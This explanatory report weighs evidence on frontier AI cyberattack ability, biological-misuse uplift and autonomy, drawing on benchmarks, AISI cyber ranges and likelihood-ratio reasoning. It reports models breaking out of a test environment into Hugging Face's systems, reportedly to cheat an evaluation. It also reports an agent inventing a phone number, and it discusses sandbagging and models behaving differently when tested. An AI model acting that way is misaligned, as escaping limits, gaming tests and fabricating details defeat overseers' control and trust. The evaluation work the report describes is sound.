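# Evidence for and against claims of AI cyberattack capability, biological misuse uplift and unsupervised task autonomy

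## The three claims and what makes a result count as evidence

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models that can also run programs, search the web and work through a task over many steps. Their developers and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test them for abilities that could do serious damage. Three claims recur in arguments over the results: that frontier models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, that they make biological misuse easier, and that they can complete increasingly long tasks without supervision.

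Safety decisions depend on these claims. Many developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient protections, and then test whether their models reach them, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and strengthened its protections for that reason. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this level means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

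### Four steps in each claim

People who disagree about whether "AI can hack" often mean different things by it, such as solving a puzzle or hacking a bank that has a security team. The table splits each claim into steps, from weakest to strongest. In the cyber and autonomy columns, the model works without human guidance.

| | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves isolated security problems | Answers hard biology questions correctly | Completes long, checkable tasks half the time |
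| 2 | Takes over a weakly defended simulated network | Helps novices produce better written work | Completes such tasks with high reliability |
| 3 | Takes over a hardened simulated network | Helps people succeed more often in a laboratory | Handles ordinary, messy work |
| 4 | Breaks into a live organisation that defends itself | Raises the chance of actual harm | Carries whole projects through |

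AI models already reach top scores on tests of isolated cyber skills. The Next Web (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, against 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A real intruder also has to combine such skills, moving from machine to machine and recovering from mistakes, so evaluators test this on simulated networks known as cyber ranges. In April 2026 AISI used a range called The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes a description of it as a "small, weakly defended network". A later range, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no planted route to compromise. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never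 did.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching them. The lack of human monitoring is a large part of how it differs from a live organisation. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. There has been at least one real intrusion. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in an internal test had got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This case shows that such an intrusion can happen, but not how often it would.

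In the biology results that CSIS collects, models do well on written tasks, but the evidence that they help people with laboratory work is weak. AISI reported in 2025 that frontier models beat expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. In another study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three.) But when 153 people attempted multi-stage laboratory work, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference, though the size of effect this rules out depends on the trial's statistical power. Even a clear improvement in laboratory work would not by itself show a higher chance of actual harm, which also depends on materials, equipment and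 how many people would try.

The usual starting point for autonomy is the time horizon, an estimate by the research organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, typically 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would take. A model that fails half its tasks still needs supervision. The tasks must also be checkable, and most office work is not. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, went outside such test suites and asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The agent completed this small but whole project once, which shows that the steps of autonomy need not come in order, since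 a model may complete a whole project long before it is reliable enough for routine work.

### The terms

*Capability* means what someone competent can get a model to do. The Zero Energy runs measured capability because AISI had switched off the models' *safeguards*, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get from a deployed model. A customer who asked the released product to attack a network would run into those safeguards. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns that knowledge scores alone overstate risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them.

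*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Much of it is building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. AISI acknowledged, for example, that a better scaffold or a bigger computing budget might have improved its Zero Energy results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats any capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions as a claim only about the configuration tested.

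*Propensity* is how often a model does something under stated conditions without being told to. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. According to OpenAI's own figures, as reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%. GPT-6 Astra is the more capable attacker but had the lower propensity, at least in this test, and a model may behave better just because it recognises that it is being tested. Low propensity can also be mistaken for a lack of capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that has strong communication skills but does worse at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate.

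*Intent* is a goal that someone attributes to a person or system to explain what it did. According to OpenAI, the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions and cheat on their evaluation. The logs can show the break-in and which files were taken, but behaviour alone does not prove that the models meant to cheat. That requires further tests, such as checking whether the behaviour stops when the supposed reward is removed.

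*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. The 4.7-fold odds above measure uplift because the comparison group had the internet. The figure is for non-experts, and a trained virologist might gain much less from the same model, or benefit at a different stage of the work.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to make claims about. When it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. The standard example is a multiple-choice test on textbook biology, which does not obviously measure the ability to coach someone through laboratory work.

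### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A result supports a claim to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A result raises the odds of the claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1, lowers them if the ratio is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

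In a hypothetical case, a reviewer thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Models that have it pass a certain test 95% of the time. Models that lack it pass 60% of the time, perhaps because answers have leaked into the training data or because the test is easier than the real task. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the capability and 19 of those pass, while 80 lack it and 48 of those pass. Only 19 of the 67 passes come from capable models, so a pass raises the probability from 20% to about 28%. Only one of the 33 failures comes from a capable model, so a failure lowers the probability to about 3%. A pass multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and a failure divides them by 8. The test is therefore much better at ruling out the capability than at confirming it, and a headline announcing that a model "passed" should change readers' estimates only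 a little.

Medicine has long used this distinction. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, advise doctors that a highly sensitive test, which rarely misses the disease, is most useful when negative, and a highly specific test, which rarely flags healthy people, is most useful when positive. They also show how much the meaning of a result depends on the starting probability. A positive result on one HIV test means about a 14% chance of infection for someone from a population where 0.24% have the virus, and about 95% where 23.1% do. Readers of AI results differ in their starting points at least as much. In the invented case, a pass would move someone who began at 50% to about 61%, and someone who began at 5% to about 8%, without either making a mistake.

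Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which kind a tester is facing. The strength of the evidence also depends on how rare the misbehavior is. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harmful answer. If the question is whether the model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or once in 200, that result cuts the odds of the worse rate by a factor of about 14. If the question is whether it misbehaves once in 1,000 or once in 2,000, the same result multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 0.77, which is close to no information.

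In practice nobody knows the 95% and the 60%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who tried applying likelihood ratios to a developer's argument that its model could not covertly work against its overseers. Two of them found this useful for thinking through the evidence, but the review gives no point estimates in its main text because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured what they were meant to measure and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The ratio is therefore more useful as a reminder to ask how likely each result would be if the claim were false than as a way to calculate percentages.

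### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

When a model completes a task, it shows that it can do that task under the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. A pass does not automatically establish the broader claim that the task stands for, so the reviewer in the invented example can see a genuine pass and still give that claim only a 28% probability.

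A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations therefore cannot set upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the best a model can do. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, where it at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A model might also underperform deliberately when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

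They allow one exception, though they doubt that current tests meet its conditions. For human misuse, evaluators need only find what an attacker could find, so a failure could count as evidence if the testers were better than any likely attacker and had advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. Even this would not be enough for a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

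A failure can still lower a probability without setting a bound. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from an organisation that works on biological risk, argues that when a properly elicited model does badly and clearly lacks certain knowledge, we should be more confident that it poses no corresponding risk. Poor elicitation makes a failure much weaker evidence, but may not affect the strength of a success as evidence. In the invented example, if poor elicitation halves both pass rates, to 47.5% and 30%, a pass still raises the probability to 28%, as before. A failure now lowers it from 20% to only about 16%, compared with 3% in the well-run test.

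Barnett and Thiergart are right about upper bounds, but their claim that a failure is not strong evidence on its own holds only where a capable model could easily have failed too. Testers can check this to some degree. Two other models repeatedly solved the Zero Energy range, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there are some evidence about Sol's ability, although it might have succeeded with a different scaffold or a larger budget. If no model had solved the range, Sol's failures might have reflected only a bad set-up. Barnett and Thiergart also thought that later models might need less scaffolding, which would make elicitation easier. However, SecureBio considers models' awareness of being tested an increasingly relevant source of doubt.

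Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on how developers should run such tests, recommends setting the score that triggers action below the level that would be dangerous. How wide this margin should be depends on the stakes. SecureBio stresses that in biology a wrongly reassuring result does far more harm than a false alarm, and on that view the 3% left over after a good test may still be too much. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

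### SecureBio's ordering, and how far it travels

SecureBio ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, drawn from past weapons attempts, expert interviews and forecasting exercises. These are cheap and got the field started, but they rarely persuade sceptics. The second tier is evaluations, which range from multiple-choice exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to rerun on each new model. The third tier is uplift studies in real laboratories, which provide the most convincing evidence about what people can actually do with AI. A well-powered study costs millions, and nobody can repeat it for every release. A small design flaw may also produce a null result that people read as "no risk" when the trial was unable to detect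 one. The top tier is actual incidents and near-misses, but even then AI's contribution would be hard to prove, because the people most likely to cause the first ones could almost have managed without it.

Demonstrations, such as a striking transcript of a conversation with a model, have no tier of their own. SecureBio accepts that a demonstration can serve as an existence proof, but sees demonstrations mainly as a way to present evidence from evaluations and real-world studies, not as a substitute for it. When a transcript was selected for its effect, readers can't tell how many unremarkable ones were left out.

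This ordering fits biology because each tier gets closer to physical work, and physical work is where much of the remaining difficulty lies. In cyber the distance is shorter. A working exploit against real software is the same object inside a test and outside it, so evaluations can come much nearer to the act itself, and a demonstration can carry real weight: GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing, and OpenAI disclosed both to the software's maintainers, who are in a position to check. Uplift studies, on the other hand, matter less for the claim that models attack on their own, since that claim leaves no human participant to assist. (AISI did not measure how much its tested models could help a human attacker, which is a separate question.)

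There is also a good deal of top-tier evidence on cyber. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises an NCSC review covering 337 incidents, and none of the AI use that the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This is evidence against the strong claim that AI enables new kinds of attack, but we can learn little from it about whether AI makes familiar attacks faster or more frequent. SecureBio's attribution problem applies here too, because an investigator who finds that AI was used in an attack still has to work out whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

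The ordering has to change more for autonomy. The claim is about getting work done, so the closest equivalent to an incident record is a record of what agents accomplish, and fail to accomplish, in ordinary jobs. One-off demonstrations also matter more. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of their app experiment at about $1,000 and that of an Anthropic project, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, at about $20,000. Nobody will run such projects hundreds of times to get an average. Kapoor and colleagues defend them as early warning, because measuring typical performance requires large samples but finding out what is possible at best does not. They concede that a single success says little about the next attempt when the underlying success rate is low, that human help can obscure who did the work, and that the write-ups often come only from the experimenters. A project finished under those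 conditions is good evidence that an agent can complete such a project, but poor evidence that an employer could leave the next one to an agent unsupervised.

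## Fixed tests of knowledge and single skills

A fixed test, or benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks that stays the same for every model. Its makers collect the items, decide what counts as a correct answer and often have human experts take the same test. Because rerunning a test takes little work, benchmark scores are usually the first evidence anyone has about a new release. They are evidence about the first step in the biology and cyber claims, which is whether a model can answer hard questions and solve isolated security problems.

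### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Each of its 322 questions describes a situation in a virology laboratory, and the answerer must identify the problem or decide what to do next. Of these questions, 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed these without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped every question that non-experts could answer with a web search and left out some material it judged too hazardous.

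The test comes in an open-ended form and a multiple-response form, in which the answerer must select all the correct answers. If a question has five statements and only a perfect set of choices counts, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get just 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who guesses at random will get about 3%. A low score on the multiple-response form therefore does not mean that the person knows little.

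The virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them only questions from the areas they had named as their strengths and they had access to the internet, as *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* points out. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025, and it beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, had already passed the median expert. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert, as only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Later models can still score higher on the test, but the share of experts they beat can't rise any further. A revised version of the test has 279 questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, puts experts at 21.1% on the text-only part of it.

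o3 outscored 94% of virologists on the test, but that does not show it was a better virologist than they were. The official answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio attributes the gap to models having absorbed the whole field's consensus from papers, forums and patents, while any one expert knows only part of it. In a real laboratory, that expert would ask a colleague. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the official one. When models outscore the people who wrote the answers, it is hard to tell which answer is wrong. Percentiles can also rest on little data, as in another SecureBio test where the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

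The scores do support the narrower conclusion that someone who can describe a laboratory problem to one of these models will often get advice as good as a specialist's. SecureBio accepts that describing a problem in such detail already takes some expertise, but argues that manuals and the same models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the test starts. That is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because it did not include beginners using a model.

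Refusals make models harder to compare. On a related SecureBio test about human pathogens of particular concern, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score reflects refusal training as well as capability. If they leave refusals out, the score is closer to capability but covers only the questions the model answered, which may not be typical. A model may also refuse and still help the user. On some protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined and then gave much of the answer as a safer "alternative".

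### Capture-the-flag puzzles and exploit benchmarks

Cyber tests have an advantage over biology tests because a computer can check most of the answers. In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets a target system with a hidden string of text and passes if it recovers the string. AISI has its own suites of these puzzles at four difficulty levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". However, puzzle-setters plant the flaws, usually in fairly small programs, so newer benchmarks use vulnerabilities from real software. In the hardest of these benchmarks, the model has to write an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability.

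| | What the model gets | What counts as success | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | One of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions | Recovering the hidden string | Whatever the puzzle-setter built in |
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of one of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one | Hardly tested, since a crash is enough |
| ExploitGym | One of 898 past vulnerabilities, with source code and an input that triggers it | Running unauthorised code by means of that vulnerability | Off by default |
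| ExploitBench | One of 41 past vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with source code and the official repair | Progress up a 16-step ladder that ends in running the attacker's own code | On |

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can exploit vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and in the core of the Linux operating system. A model succeeds if it reads a secret that only unauthorised code could reach and an AI judge confirms that it used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, solved 157 of the 898 tasks with a limit of two hours each. GPT-5.5 solved 120. For these runs the researchers had switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program sits in memory so that an attacker cannot predict it. When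 they switched the defences on and reran the solved tasks, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models with the defences on. Every target is a V8 flaw for which Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher with a working exploit. The benchmark also gives the model the official patch, which shows where the flaw is. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, although getting from a crash to full control is most of the work. *ExploitBench* therefore splits the route into 16 steps, and a program rather than an AI judge checks each one.

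In May 2026, all eight publicly available models in the comparison could reach the flawed code on nearly every bug, and five could build partial exploits that stayed inside the engine's protective sandbox. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one bug and only when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's own tests, without production safeguards.

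GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym (GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%), largely because ExploitGym and ExploitBench chose their bugs differently. Experts know or strongly suspect that every bug in ExploitBench allows an attacker to run code. ExploitGym also includes bugs that nobody has ever turned into an exploit, and its makers estimate that only 60–70% of its bugs allow an attacker to run code even with the defences off, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Astra therefore solved roughly 61–71% of the solvable tasks.

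### Epoch's index and saturated tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote that analysis to settle whether Mythos Preview was a leap in cyber skills, as Anthropic had presented it. Sceptics had replied that GPT-5.5 scored about the same on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, so that a model's standing would depend less on which tests it had been given. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-writing, but some use simulated networks and one tests defensive work. Epoch AI then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

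The sceptics had grounds for doubt because some of the early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum, so a much better model could gain only a point or two. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later and left room for higher scores, and the gap on them was large.

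The size of the lead is uncertain, because the two intervals overlap and the index depends partly on Epoch AI's judgement. Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum possible score on CyberGym, since about one description in twenty is too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects the true maximum is lower. It sets the maximum for ExploitGym at 65%, although any value from 50% up gives much the same result. The index also measures little of the ability to find vulnerabilities, as opposed to exploiting them, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code.

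New benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between the best models. ExploitBench was saturated by September, four months after its release. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk also saturated quickly, with VCT as an exception. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the five best models score within one point of each other on the pathogen test, at about twice the expert score of 31%. Once nearly every new model passes a test, the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1.

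### Leaked answers

A perfect score may also mean that the model has seen the answers. ExploitBench's bugs are public, and so are write-ups of them. Lee and Brumley's grader changes the relevant memory addresses each round, so a model cannot earn credit by copying an address from a write-up. The grader rejected 429 submissions because they used fixed addresses. A model could still have learnt the general technique from a write-up. Lee and Brumley think that the models mostly did this, much as a human researcher would draw on past cases, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

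OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more direct check, for which the company assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 and tested its models on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the turn limit.

The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much of Astra's original score came from memory, because the two sets of bugs differ in other ways. Some of the new bugs may not allow code execution at all, and the new test includes official Chrome releases as well as V8 on its own. With only 20 bugs, the standard error on the 39% could be as large as 11 percentage points. To measure memory's contribution, OpenAI would need old and new bugs of matched difficulty. The new test still makes it very unlikely that memory explains everything, provided that Astra's training data ended before the bugs became public. In a smaller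 example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that came to light after its training data ended, although it failed once the researchers turned the defences back on.

### Set-ups and budgets

The set-up around a model also affects its score, and the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's. In one arm of the ExploitBench study, Lee and Brumley sent the models occasional prompts, for instance to remind them how many turns remained. With this coaching, GPT-5.5 built partial exploits on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Gemini therefore scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 without coaching but far lower with it.

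Time limits have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour, at about 15 exploits, so a longer limit would hardly have changed its score. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well past two hours, so its score of 157 understates what it can do. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, apparently because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up, so its low score probably doesn't mean it is worse at hacking than Opus 4.6.

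### Why a score needs a theory of capability

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) argues that capability has to be inferred from benchmark scores, although people present them as direct measurements. That inference depends on assumptions about what it means to be capable at the task. Psychologists who design tests for people usually state such assumptions, while AI evaluators often leave them implicit. In an experiment reported in the paper, measured performance depended strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

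For example, the ExploitGym benchmark supports four answers to the question of how good Mythos Preview is at writing exploits.

| If capability means ... | Mythos Preview's score |
|---|---|
| exploiting the assigned flaw, defences off | 157 of 898 (17%) |
| running unauthorised code by way of any flaw, defences off | 226 of 898 (25%) |
| exploiting the assigned flaw where that is possible, defences off | 157 of about 584 (27%) |
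| exploiting the assigned flaw, defences on | 45 of 898 (5%) |

Wang and colleagues use the definition in the first row because it allows a controlled comparison between models, and because defenders often want to know how serious one particular flaw is. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the second row is arguably closer to the threat. Real targets normally have their defences on, which is a reason to prefer the last row. The figure in that row is a minimum, because the researchers retested only the tasks that the model had already solved. None of the four definitions is wrong, but a writer who gives only one figure in a headline has chosen a definition for the reader.

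Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, makes a related complaint about GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic cited a score of 87% on it as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", and a customer might take the same score to mean that the model can write a research paper. Each claim needs its own evidence of construct validity, and Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions in three subjects can represent reasoning in general.

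The same gap exists between exploit benchmarks and attacks. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and its fix, and does not grade what a real attacker would have to do next, such as making the exploit work when the software version is uncertain or getting past security monitoring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that these other skills can lag far behind. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single-skill challenges in network attack and in vulnerability research, but only 52% in evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. An attacker who gets caught has failed, however good the exploit, so an average over the three skills would be misleading.

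Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, report that Astra broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI relied on their work as well as on benchmarks when it placed the model at its Critical level.

### What low and high scores are worth

Safety decisions used to rely heavily on low scores. According to a post from METR, companies could until recently cite biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts to help rule out serious risk. That argument no longer works for frontier models, which now beat the experts on most of these tests.

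Some low scores on cyber tests are still informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 had three attempts of up to 300 turns at each ExploitBench bug, both with and without coaching, and never built even a partial exploit inside the engine. Mythos Preview's results showed that the task was feasible within the same budget. This is fairly strong evidence that Haiku 4.5 could not write browser exploits, at least without a much better scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 7 tasks on ExploitGym is weaker evidence, because the model often stopped early. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. This is a good result for the filters, but it doesn't measure what the model can do without them.

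A high score establishes the first step of a claim, that the model has the knowledge or skill tested. For the frontier models of 2026, that step is no longer in serious doubt. They answer hard virology questions better than individual virologists do, and they can turn known flaws in well-defined software into working exploits. How much more a high score shows depends on what the test left out. The biology tests left out laboratory work, and the trial with 153 novices found that access to a model gave no significant benefit there.

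## Attacks on simulated networks

On a cyber range, a model has to carry an attack through a whole simulated network, whereas exploit benchmarks stop once it controls a single program. Evaluators give the model a starting machine, some tools and an objective, such as stealing protected data. The model then works alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

### What a range adds to a puzzle

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag puzzles for its cyber tests. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A puzzle also usually has one target with a flaw somewhere in it, so the solver knows roughly where to look. On a range, the model has to work out which machines matter and in what order to attack them.

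Success in a long attack also depends on recovering from mistakes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ended the attack, the model would succeed only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it could retry each failed step once, it would succeed 92% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a mistake in one can spoil the next, so these figures are only illustrative. But they help explain why a model can be excellent at single skills and still fail on a network, and why a modest improvement in correcting errors can change the results a lot.

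### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a company network, has 32 steps in nine groups. The objective is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to combine reconnaissance, exploits, stolen credentials, moves between machines and some reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. The model has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and a simple scaffold that has it alternate between reasoning and acting. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the record of a run gets too long, the scaffold condenses it so the model can continue.

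AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours. It counts the steps completed in each run, so it could compare models before any of them finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Since three runs covered all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, the same version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

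The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a second range focused on operational technology (the computer systems that control industrial equipment). It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

The institute then received a later checkpoint, which is a newer saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. (AISI leaves the ranges out of its estimates of cyber time horizons, because it had only two of them.)

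Both ranges were easy targets in that the model started with network access, had no active defenders or defensive tools to get past, and would have faced no consequences for setting off an alarm. The only downside of a failed attempt was the tokens it used. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. The scores also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so it might have finished more often with a higher limit.

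### Zero Energy

AISI published the results for Zero Energy, the hardened range with no planted route, on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The designers of the earlier ranges had built in a path they knew would work, so a model that failed had missed something, but nobody knew whether Zero Energy had a path at all. AISI spent five months building the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

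The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart, signs or encrypts internal traffic and reserves a workstation for administrators. The model started without login credentials for any of these systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the research section.

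Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, at a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

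The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. This is evidence that they did more than follow a known procedure, which might have been enough on a range with a planted route.

Several conditions of the test limit what the result means:

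- The models' safeguards were off.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from their starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers.
- The machines had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond.
- Some Windows protections were off, including one that isolates login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation.
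- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The goal was narrow. Recovering an administrator's password data is a big step in an attack, but the models did not have to steal the company's research or stay hidden afterwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.

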